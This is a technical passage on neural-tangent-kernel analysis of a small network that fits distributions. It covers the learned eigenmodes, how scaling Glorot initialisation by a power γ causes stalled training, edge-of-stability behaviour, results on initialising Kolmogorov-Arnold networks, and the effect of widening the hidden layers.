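About 30 modes are therefore enough to recover the target, although the network has 763 parameters. Learning the later modes makes the fit worse because the data barely constrain them. The formula for the fit divides the noise along each mode by the precision with which the data determine that mode, so low precision produces a large error. Stopping after 20,000 steps prevents the network from learning most of the later modes.

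The check on the kernel also went well. The calculated fits started from fresh random networks but still agreed with the trained ones at 50, 700 and 20,000 steps. Chiefa and colleagues could not explain the one clear exception, the uncertainty of a single distribution at small x. Even the kernel from before training gave good results, so this small network was close to lazy from the beginning.

That changed when they made the initial weights smaller. The usual rule for such networks, Glorot initialisation, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the total number of units in the two layers it connects. They raised this variance to a power γ, so γ = 1 gives the usual rule and a larger γ gives smaller weights.

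| γ | Nonzero modes before training | Course of the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | falls smoothly |
| 3 | 33 | stalls, then drops at about step 2,500 |
| 4 | 25 | stalls, then drops at about step 5,400 |
| 5 | 15 | stalls beyond step 10,000, and in 22 of 120 runs to the end |

With very small weights, tanh is almost linear, so the outputs, before the fixed factors multiply them, can only be combinations of 1, x and log x, which cannot describe the distributions. While the loss stalls, the initial kernel predicts it correctly. When the loss drops, most of the eigenvalues grow by several orders of magnitude and the initial kernel no longer predicts it. If the loss stays near its starting value and the kernel has few nonzero modes, the initial weights are probably too small. A longer run or a larger initialisation would solve the problem, but the larger initialisation takes less compute.

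At a fixed learning rate, weights slightly larger than usual (γ near 0.6) gave the lowest validation loss and the fastest training. Part of this gain is probably just from faster training, since larger weights also mean larger eigenvalues. The usual rule already put the network at 95% of its stability limit, and networks with γ below 1 started above the limit. Their largest eigenvalue then fell until it reached the limit, as at the edge of stability.

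Initialisation also matters in Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions during training. In *Initialization Schemes for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rigas, Alexandridis and colleagues (2025) set the initial scales of two groups of weights by powers of the layer size and searched over 81 pairs of exponents. The best pair for each network nearly always beat the default, but picking the best of 81 makes that comparison too favourable. A single fixed pair is a fairer test, and it improved both the loss and the error in 88% to 98% of cases when fitting five functions, but in only 55% to 83% when solving three differential equations. A tuned scale therefore seems to carry over between similar problems, and less well to different ones.

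Finally, Chiefa and colleagues widened both hidden layers of their network to 500 units, which raised the number of parameters to about 256,000. This did not act like a larger γ. The usual rule gives wider layers smaller weights, but each unit also adds up more inputs, which makes up for the difference. The loss fell smoothly, without stalling.

The largest eigenvalues did increase, so they had to lower the learning rate to 10⁻⁷. After 20,000 steps, the wide network had covered only a tenth of the small one's training time ηt, and its loss was still falling. Even at equal ηt, the two networks' loss curves differed. With only five runs of an unfinished fit, we can't tell from this comparison which width gives the better distributions.
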